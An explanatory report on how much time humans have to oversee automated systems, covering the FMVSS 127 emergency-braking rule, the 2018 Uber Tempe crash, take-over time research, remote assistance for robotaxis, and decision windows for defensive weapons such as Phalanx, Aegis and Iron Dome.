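Nearly all new American cars already have AEB, mostly because of a voluntary pledge by automakers that set a low standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could satisfy the pledge by slowing the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a single test from 12 or 25 mph. Many current systems do much better.

NHTSA adopted a far stricter standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 and expected it to save at least 362 lives a year. That November, responding to carmakers who wanted changes, the agency clarified some details but kept the main requirements (NHTSA, 2024). UN Regulation 152 is less demanding on most points.

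| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Must operate for vehicles ahead | above 10 and below 145 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Must operate for pedestrians | above 10 and below 73 km/h | 20 to 60 km/h |
| Stationary car ahead | no contact from up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | no contact from up to about 40 km/h; a slower impact is acceptable above that |
| Manual off switch | not allowed if that is its only purpose | allowed, but the system must come back on at the next start |

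The American no-contact tests use a dummy car and pedestrian mannequins, and some of the pedestrian tests are done in the dark. In the tests from 80 to 100 km/h, a robot presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who brakes too weakly, so NHTSA does not expect the system to avoid the crash without the driver's help at the highest speeds. In another test, both cars travel at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m (0.54 seconds) apart, before the front car brakes.

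Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven test runs. NHTSA refused both requests. It also requires the car to alert the driver if a fault or a dirty sensor prevents the system from meeting the standard.

The standard includes two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 m/s², in either test. Steel plates and parked cars are well-known causes of false alarms, but a car could pass both tests and still brake for something they don't cover, such as the shadow of a bridge.

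The ban on a dedicated off switch limits what drivers can decide in advance. Carmakers asked for permission to fit one, and NHTSA replied that the standard already addressed their concerns because it lets the system deactivate itself in certain situations. A good argument for the ban is that the person who turns the system off is often not the one who gets hurt. For example, Uber had disabled the factory system on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

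### The dispute over the deadline

Carmakers mainly objected that the no-contact requirement was not practicable. In NHTSA's research on 2023 models, only one car avoided contact at every test speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the average new car and that its makers had not designed it to meet the standard. It also cited IIHS tests with a stationary car at 70 km/h, in which the share of models that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. American law allows NHTSA to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology, so the agency did not have to show that existing cars could pass.

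The carmakers' association sued in January 2025. It argued that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, the National Law Review reported.

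On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had not consistently avoided contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's head as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek.

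The extension is only a proposal, despite the headline of NHTSA's announcement. The public has 60 days to comment once the official notice appears, and the 2029 and 2030 deadlines stand unless NHTSA adopts a final rule changing them.

### A slow driver does not make a good machine

The usual argument that emergency braking is necessary is that the driver cannot react in time. The dispute over FMVSS 127 is about the braking system, so drivers' reaction times have no bearing on it. In the pedestrian example at 50 km/h, the system stops the car in time only if it recognises the pedestrian at 20 m. If it does so 60% of the time, the other 40% of pedestrians are no better off than with an unaided driver. Drivers' slow reactions give engineers a reason to look for another solution, but engineers still have to show that the system works, how often it brakes unnecessarily, and that a simpler measure,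 such as a lower speed limit, would not do better.

NHTSA said automatic emergency braking was meant to prevent crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. Many of these drivers had enough time to brake but were looking elsewhere, and a more attentive driver might have managed without the system. This is still an excellent reason to fit it, since everyone is inattentive sometimes. But it justifies a backup that acts after the driver has had a chance to brake, which gives the machine much less control than handing over the whole task.

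### Why few people object

Emergency braking is probably the most widely accepted case of a machine that acts without human approval. One reason is that it does little more than slow the car for a second or two, and then the driver is in charge again. It does not steer or, in ordinary use, choose whom to put at risk.

Another reason is that designers can safely assume the driver wants to avoid a crash, as they can assume a pilot wants the aircraft to pull itself clear of the ground. The pedestrian, who had no say, wants the same thing. People can also judge how well the system works from millions of crashes.

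Braking unnecessarily also usually does little harm. A car that brakes briefly for a shadow only annoys its driver, provided the following driver has kept a safe distance. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, so it makes sense to tolerate quite a few false alarms for each crash prevented. However, drivers who get too many may stop trusting the system or look for a way to disable it.

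People accept automatic braking less readily where a false alarm is more dangerous. The truckers who complained to regulators drive vehicles that can weigh 36 tonnes and sometimes carry liquid that moves around in the tank. If one of these trucks stops in a traffic lane for no reason, the drivers behind it may have no more time to react than the driver in the pedestrian example.

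## Can a driver or remote operator take over from an automated car in time?

Unlike emergency braking, which backs up a human driver, a self-driving car often has a person as its backup, either behind the wheel or in an office that may be in another country. After a clear warning, most people can take over within a few seconds, although some need much longer. A person who has to notice the danger without a warning may not react at all.

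The best-known failure of such a backup happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A test car from the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, which steered, accelerated and braked along a fixed route. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

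### The last six seconds

The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. They replace slightly different figures in the board's preliminary report. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h, just under the speed limit.

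| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | looks down |
| 5.6 | radar detects Herzberg 107 m ahead and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | – |
| 5.2 | lidar (a laser scanner) registers an unknown, stationary object | – |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | – |
| 2.6 | classification changes to "bicycle", soon predicted to travel along the next lane | – |
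| 1.5 | "unknown" again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | – |
| 1.2 | "bicycle" in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second | looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | – |
| 0.02 | – | turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | hits Herzberg at 63 km/h | – |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

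The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also treated vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes and unknown objects as stationary. The engineers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

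Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had the system wait for a second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. They defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it braked as hard as its settings allowed. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and slowed gently.

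If the car had braked without the delay, it would have hit Herzberg at an estimated 23 km/h. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 70 km/h. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in just under 21 m. The estimate assumes that the brakes took 0.2 seconds to build up force and then braked fully.

### What the operator and Uber could have done

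The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. By the time she looked up, the car was too close to Herzberg to stop before reaching her.

The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 m away. It calculated that braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the car's whole stopping time. By the formula used for the pedestrian 20 m ahead, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. Both figures are longer than the 1.5 seconds that Green gives for a surprised driver.

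Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

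Volvo had an obvious interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result when it drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, its engineers had enabled the two systems to work together by changing the radar frequencies and deciding which system's braking command should take priority.

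The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

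Uber had no safety division at the time. In autumn 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

### Why watching is harder than driving

The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at noticing them. This is called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force by having people watch a clock hand that occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, even though they had nothing else to do.

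People who learn that a machine rarely fails check it less carefully and turn their attention to something else, a related problem called automation complacency. Research reviewed by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Improving an automated car can therefore make its human backup less reliable. The Uber operator had completed the 18 km test route 73 times in automated mode, about 1,300 km, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. The NTSB had also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, which need constant supervision.

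Even an attentive supervisor has a harder decision than a driver, who can brake on seeing a pedestrian. The supervisor also has to judge whether the car has detected the pedestrian, and the first sign that it has not may be that it fails to slow down. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they had to wait to see what the car would do, and waiting used up the time in which they could act.

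A warning makes a large difference. About 19 minutes before the crash, the Uber system announced that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h, which helps even if the operator is no more attentive than before.

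### How long it takes to take over

At Level 3, drivers may look away from the road because the car is supposed to warn them when it needs help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of how quickly they respond. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and includes Level 2 systems. Take-over time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

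To find out what affects this time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a screen or text, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Any take-over request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
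| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The asterisks mark results that rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, which fits the small differences Woods and colleagues found in their button-pressing test.

Drivers who have more time to respond take longer because they first check the mirrors, look at the traffic and adjust their position. A quick take-over can be a bad sign, since people under time pressure sometimes brake or steer too violently. People can therefore take over in less than the average of 2.72 seconds, but that average is not enough time for them to do it well.

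Average take-over times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. A few very late responses pull the mean above the median, and in 14 studies that reported both, the mean was about 12% higher. As an illustration, suppose individual times follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with this ratio of mean to median and a mean of 2.72 seconds. Half of drivers would then respond within 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds, one in 100 more than 7.4 seconds, and about one in 600 more than ten seconds.

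The longest delays on real roads may well be worse than these studies suggest. The averages leave out drivers who never responded, and hardly any study could include someone who had fallen deeply asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe, because crashes depend on these extreme cases. Almost all the studies also used driving simulators, where drivers are in no danger if they respond late.

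Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 publications to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds, but some found that drivers still did not understand the traffic around them well. The studies recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the situation and what counted as a good result.

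Experiments usually count a driver as having taken over at the first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by two degrees. The driver then still has to avoid the obstacle or settle the car in its lane. In ten studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make the first input, and the recommended time was about 6 seconds longer. Regaining control therefore takes several times as long as the interval most experiments measure.

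Allowing much more time does not fully solve the problem, because drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need, for instance by tracking the driver's eyes with a camera, and add a safety margin. This is sensible for a driver who is holding a phone, but it works only if the car's sensors can detect the problem early enough to give the driver that much time.

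### Ten seconds, and then the car stops

UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. It covered speeds up to 60 km/h when states adopted it in 2020, and they later raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system is about to reach its limits, it must issue a take-over request and continue driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car stops itself with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop, unless it has a severe fault.

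At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while stopping, so it has to request a takeover more than 500 m before a situation it cannot handle. It can do this for a motorway exit, which is on the map, but usually not for a lorry that has stopped around a bend. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 m, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds.

For that reason, Regulation 157 requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself, by braking or steering. The driver's ten seconds are for problems that develop slowly or that the car can predict. If the driver is asleep, the car may stop somewhere inconvenient and sometimes dangerous, since other vehicles can hit a stationary car on a motorway. This is still much better than a design in which neither the driver nor the car brakes.

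The rule therefore allows for some drivers not responding, and does not rely on an average reaction time. Uber's design had no comparable provision. If the operator failed to act, the car was designed to slow down gently, even if it would hit someone.

### Help from an office

A car without a driver may still have people who assist it remotely. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had about 70 such agents on duty at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reported that Waymo had 3,000 cars and that about half of the agents worked in the Philippines. With roughly one agent for every 43 cars, the agents cannot watch every car continuously.

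Remote agents would also have little time to brake. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so half of all messages take longer than that. If a command takes as long to reach the car as the picture took to reach the agent, the connection alone uses up 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The driver at 50 km/h had 0.57 seconds to start braking for the pedestrian 20 m ahead. An agent in the United States would have 0.27 seconds of that left, and an agent abroad 0.07. Even the volunteers in Woods and colleagues' button-pressing test needed 0.21 seconds to respond.

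Waymo's remote agents mostly give advice. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a blocked lane or an unexpected construction zone, it sends them a question, and the software can use or reject the answer. In rare cases, staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at about 3 km/h, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

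It is reasonable for the car to make the decisions that must be made within a second and for people to help with those that can wait. An extra half second hardly matters when a car is standing still in front of roadworks. But the remote agent can give a wrong answer, and safety then depends on whether the car rejects it. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about their remote assistance. All of them said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argued that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car cast doubt on this. The companies also differed in how much delay they accepted. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has asked federal safety officials to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

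On 26 June 2026, the American regulator NHTSA proposed to change FMVSS 135, its brake standard for cars and light trucks, which requires a foot pedal. Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals would be exempt from that requirement, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026), but a system on board would have to command the brakes. Manufacturers could not build a car that brakes only when it receives a signal from outside, so a lost connection could not leave it without brakes. The proposal does not rule out adding a remote stop command.

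Such cars would still have to stop within the current distances, but the test would start when the electronic command is sent rather than when someone presses the brake pedal. It would therefore check whether the car can stop, but not whether its software detects the need to stop. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real traffic.

In the proposal, NHTSA also took no position on how passengers should be able to direct the car to stop. AAMVA, the association of North American vehicle licensing authorities, objected to this in its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026). It wants cars to keep manual brakes, partly so that firefighters and police can control them in an emergency. But Mondaq points out that a passenger could press a pedal by accident or deliberately interfere with the car's driving. A pedal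 gives passengers more control, but it may not make them safer if they are not watching the road.

### Who gets the blame

People who serve as the backup for an automated system may be blamed for accidents they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

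The Tempe crash seems to fit. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The people who chose to disable the car's factory-installed automatic braking, delay the self-driving system's braking and remove the second operator faced no charges.

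But the operator broke a rule she knew, and someone watching the road would probably have had time to brake. The case therefore does not fully fit Elish's concept, and it is hard to argue that the operator deserved no blame.

Whether Uber was entitled to rely on her is a separate question from her guilt. Uber needed nearly every operator to stay attentive, but it had evidence that they would not, since even occasional checks had already caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. Each of them could have put the phone away, but it was predictable that some operator would not, and Uber had removed the equipment that might have stopped the car when that happened.

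A clearer case of a moral crumple zone would be an operator who watched the road, reasonably expected the car to brake, and heard the first alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects people from some of this blame. The person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not liable for how it drives itself, but becomes responsible for the driving again once the period for responding to a take-over request has ended. Whether that is fair depends on whether the period is long enough for the slowest drivers to take over, as well as the average one.

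## Which defensive weapons leave no time to approve each shot?

The only defensive weapons that clearly leave no time for a person to approve each shot are the systems that protect armoured vehicles from rockets fired at close range. The guns and missiles that defend ships, bases and cities often leave seconds or even minutes to decide on a single target, and automatic fire is one of several settings. Crews have the strongest reason to choose automatic fire when they detect a missile late or when many missiles arrive together.

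### A rocket fired at a tank

An active protection system is a set of sensors and small explosive launchers on an armoured vehicle. When someone fires a rocket at the vehicle, radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensors detect the rocket and a computer calculates its speed and path. If the rocket is going to hit, the computer selects a launcher and a moment to fire, and a blast or a spray of fragments destroys or deflects the rocket. If it is going to miss, the Israeli Trophy system holds fire to save ammunition (Dean, 2024, *Active protection systems*).

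The crew takes no part in this sequence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covered 17 models, all built to go from detection to firing without a person. The crew can switch the system off, but has almost no time to do so once a rocket is in the air.

A rocket fired from 100 m away at an average of 250 m/s arrives in 0.4 seconds. This speed is realistic for the RPG-7, a very common shoulder-fired weapon. According to TRADOC's *Soviet RPG-7 Antitank Grenade Launcher* (1976), a US Army training bulletin, the grenade leaves the launcher at 117 m/s, its rocket motor ignites after about 11 m, and it accelerates to at most 294 m/s. If it reached that top speed as soon as the motor ignited, it would cover the first 11 m in 0.09 seconds and the other 89 m in 0.30 seconds. A real grenade takes slightly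 longer because it needs time to accelerate.

The rocket travels more than 50 m in the 0.21 seconds that Woods and colleagues' volunteers needed just to press a button. People who had to tell an armed target from an unarmed one took at least 0.55 seconds on average, longer than the rocket's whole flight.

Even an automatic system can react too slowly to stop a grenade fired from close range. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop an RPG-7 grenade only if it is fired from at least 30 to 100 m away. A system that reacts in 0.0005 seconds can stop one fired from within 10 m. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall says its StrikeShield system reacts in 0.00056 seconds.

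The crew has more time when the attacker is further away. From 300 m, the distance that Soviet instructors recommended, an RPG-7 grenade takes about 1.1 seconds to arrive. The Russian Konkurs guided missile has a range of 4 km. If such a missile flies at 200 m/s and the vehicle's sensors detect it 1.5 km away, the crew has up to 7.5 seconds, minus the time the system needs to fire. Engineers could let the crew veto some of these shots, but the crew would have little to decide, since the main reason to hold fire would be that someone is standing too close to the tank.

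People near a defensive weapon may not realise at first that it has fired. In Australian Defence Magazine, an Israeli officer describes how tank commanders meeting inside a house during the 2014 war in Gaza heard a bang and did not at first understand it. Trophy had destroyed a rocket fired from about 300 m away at a tank outside, while another crew member was on top of the tank.

People therefore have to consider bystanders before the attack. The Congressional Research Service warns that crews may have to switch these systems off when foot soldiers or civilians are close by, which leaves the vehicle less protected in cities, where attackers can easily get near it. Designers can reduce the danger to bystanders. The American Iron Curtain system intercepts rockets centimetres from the vehicle, partly to protect people nearby, and other systems use smoke or jamming instead of explosives. Designers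 also decide what a system does when nobody can supervise it. Published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if the link to its operator fails.

### Missiles that skim the sea

On American cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis system connects the radar, computers and weapons. The radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Computers merge the data from different sensors into one track for each object. Operators then select a weapon, and the computers calculate when to fire and where to intercept the target (Watermolen, *The shield of the fleet*, 2025). Aegis also has a fully automatic mode, but SIPRI reports that navies reserve it for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

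The Phalanx gun is for threats that get past a ship's other defenses. It can search for a target, evaluate and track it, fire, and check whether the target was destroyed, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). SIPRI lists three tests that an object must pass before the gun fires, none of which establishes what the object is: it is getting closer, its predicted path leads to the ship, and its speed is between two limits that the crew can adjust.

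The crew chooses the mode, sets the limits and can stop the gun. SIPRI found little public information about how navies use such guns, but assumes that they normally run with a human on the loop. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, an online training text, describes an American system that links a ship's sensors and weapons and can either recommend that the operators fire or fire by itself.

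### How far away a ship can detect a missile

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. Suppose a radar is at height *h* above the sea and its line of sight touches the surface at distance *d*. This line and the Earth's radius *R* are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side runs from the Earth's centre to the radar, so *d*² + *R*² = (*R* + *h*)². Since *h* is tiny compared with *R*, *d* is almost exactly √(2*Rh*).

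The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further. Engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,495 km. With *h* in metres and *d* in kilometres, this gives *d* = 4.12√*h*. The missile's own height extends the distance in the same way:

*radar horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

A missile flying 5 m above the waves stays below the horizon of a radar 20 m up a mast until it is about 28 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m, that distance is about 235 km.

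The table gives the time left after detection for a missile flying at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, and for one flying at 1,000 m/s, nearly three times the speed of sound. The times are based on a gun that must start firing when the missile is 2 km away, and an interceptor that flies at 1,000 m/s and should meet the missile 10 km from the ship.

| Radar | Missile speed | Until impact | Until the gun must fire | Until the interceptor must launch |
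|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a mast | 1,000 m/s | 28 s | 26 s | 8 s |
| On a mast | 300 m/s | 93 s | 87 s | 50 s |
| On an aircraft | 1,000 m/s | 235 s | 233 s | 215 s |
| On an aircraft | 300 m/s | 783 s | 777 s | 740 s |

Volunteers in Kaza and colleagues' radar task took 9 to 15 seconds to check one object. At that speed, an operator could check a single fast missile before the gun had to fire, but not before the interceptor had to launch. With a slower missile, the operator would also have time to deliberate.

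Approval still increases the risk to the ship, because the missile gets closer while the operator checks it. If the ship launches an interceptor as soon as it detects the fast missile, the two meet 14 km away. If that interceptor misses, a second can meet the missile at 7 km and a third at 3.5 km. An operator who takes 12 seconds to approve reduces these distances to 8 km, 4 km and 2 km. If interceptors do not work closer than 3 km, the ship loses one of its three chances. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of success, the risk that the missile gets through rises from 2.7% to 9%. A captain may well find that increase unacceptable, even though the operator has time to approve.

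These times assume that the radar detects the missile at the horizon. Reflections from the waves can delay detection, and an attacker can launch from nearby. If the crew learns of a fast missile only when it is 5 km away, the gun has to fire within 3 seconds. A crew member could press a button in that time but could not check what the object was.

A taller mast would help only a little, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the mast's height. Doubling the height to 40 m adds less than 8 km of detection range, or 8 seconds of warning against the fast missile. A radar aircraft adds more than three minutes, but it has to be in the air, with its radar pointed in the right direction, and connected to the ship.

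### Rockets and aircraft over land

Ground-based air defences range from guns that protect a single base to missile batteries that protect a city. Their radar tracks objects, and their computers predict the objects' paths and rank the threats. Israel's Iron Dome also predicts where a rocket will land, which helps determine whether to fire an interceptor at it.

Crews of Iron Dome or the American Patriot can either approve each shot or let the system fire under their supervision, and SIPRI reports that the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. The British Rapier missile system can take only 6 seconds from detection to launch.

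Unguided rockets can give surprisingly long warning because they follow a high arc. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees stays in the air for √(2 × range ÷ *g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². That is about 32 seconds from 5 km away and 90 seconds from 40 km. If the radar needs 5 seconds to predict the path and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the rocket, the operator has about 12 seconds to approve the shot at the shorter range and 70 at the longer. Over the same distance, a steeper launch means a longer flight.

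Patriot also shoots at aircraft. An aircraft flying towards the battery at 250 m/s, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner, takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 km. Aircraft are the targets that most need human judgment, and they are often the ones the crew has the most time to assess. A crew could let the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles and still approve every shot at an aircraft, although it would have less time if the aircraft appeared from behind a hill.

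### When many missiles arrive at once

An attacker can also overwhelm a defence by launching many missiles together, which is called a saturation attack. If six fast missiles cross a ship's radar horizon at the same moment, the crew still has 26 seconds before the gun must fire, or little more than 4 seconds per missile. An operator who takes 12 seconds to check each object can check only two of them. Six slower missiles would leave the crew 87 seconds, enough for one operator to check all six.

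Speed and saturation are different reasons for automatic fire. Extra operators would not help the tank, because they cannot make a single decision take less than 0.4 seconds. But three operators could check the six fast missiles in 24 seconds if they divided the work perfectly. Earlier detection would also help, as would software that removed harmless objects from the list. If 30 rockets are heading towards a city and Iron Dome predicts that 20 of them will land in fields, an operator with 70 seconds has 7 seconds for each of the others instead of 2.3. An operator could also approve fire against a group at once, though this means judging the attack as a whole, not each object. American policy on autonomous weapons also lists time-critical and saturation attacks separately.

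Automatic fire alone does not solve the problem of saturation, because each weapon can still engage only a limited number of missiles. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds. If each missile takes 2 seconds of fire, the gun can engage ten before someone has to reload it. But a fast missile crosses the last 2 km in 2 seconds, so the gun could stop only one of six that arrived together, even if no one had to approve the shots. Stopping the rest would require more guns or longer-range interceptors.

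Attackers exploit the same limits on land. The Congressional Research Service describes volleys of rockets fired at one vehicle, and a Russian launcher, the RPG-30, that fires a small decoy a fraction of a second before the main rocket. The decoy is meant to draw the protection system's shot. Faster approval would not help, because the vehicle needs either sensors that can distinguish the two rockets or a second launcher ready to fire.

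### Where automatic fire is one option

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, but this ability does not show that they must operate that way. The results below apply the same assumptions to the examples above.

| Weapon and attack | Longest time for approval | What a person could do |
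|---|---|---|
| Active protection, rocket from 100 m | less than 0.4 s | nothing useful |
| Active protection, guided missile detected at 1.5 km | less than 7.5 s | perhaps veto the shot |
| Ship's gun, fast missile detected at 5 km | 3 s | react, but not check the target |
| Ship's gun, fast missile detected at 28 km | 26 s | check one or two targets |
| Ship's interceptor, slower missile detected at 28 km | 50 s | check a few targets, or deliberate about one |
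| Iron Dome, rocket from 40 km | 70 s | check several targets |

Individual approval is physically impossible only in the first row. In the third, someone could still press the button but could not make an informed decision. In the others, crews may prefer automatic fire because people are slow, tired or busy, or because a second chance to intercept matters more than a human check. Those can be good reasons, but one has to weigh them against the risk of shooting at the wrong thing, which is small for a rocket in a high arc and much larger for an aircraft.

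The same weapon can also move between rows from one day to the next. A ship far out at sea with a radar aircraft overhead has minutes to decide whether to fire, while the same ship in a narrow strait may have seconds. If the captain leaves the gun in automatic mode in both places, the necessity claim does not justify it on the open sea, where there is time to approve each shot.

### Why these weapons are easier to accept

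*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, notes that older weapons of this kind have mostly been defensive, often stayed in one place with their operator nearby, and could attack only limited types of target. These features make mistakes less likely or less serious. Nobody is on board a missile, so destroying it does not in itself kill anyone. A small defended area is easier to keep clear of other people, and a crew on the spot may notice that something is wrong.

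These reasons fail when the target has people aboard. An airliner cruises at close to the speed of a slower missile, so a weapon may not be able to tell them apart by speed alone. Electronic identification can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply is not necessarily hostile. SIPRI also found that such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. Crews have mistakenly fired on aircraft both with and without automatic fire. USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

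Crowded airspace makes the problem worse. Operators usually enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and define zones where it is safe to fire. This works well over an empty sea, but near a busy airport these firing zones are smaller, and an aircraft that leaves its planned route may enter one.

Even a correct shot over a city can hurt people, because fragments of the rocket and the interceptor fall to the ground. A Phalanx gun fires 150 rounds in a two-second burst, and those that miss also fall unless they are made to self-destruct. The land-based version can engage only incoming projectiles, while the version on ships can also attack fast boats, according to SIPRI. It attributes this difference mainly to the greater danger to bystanders on land.

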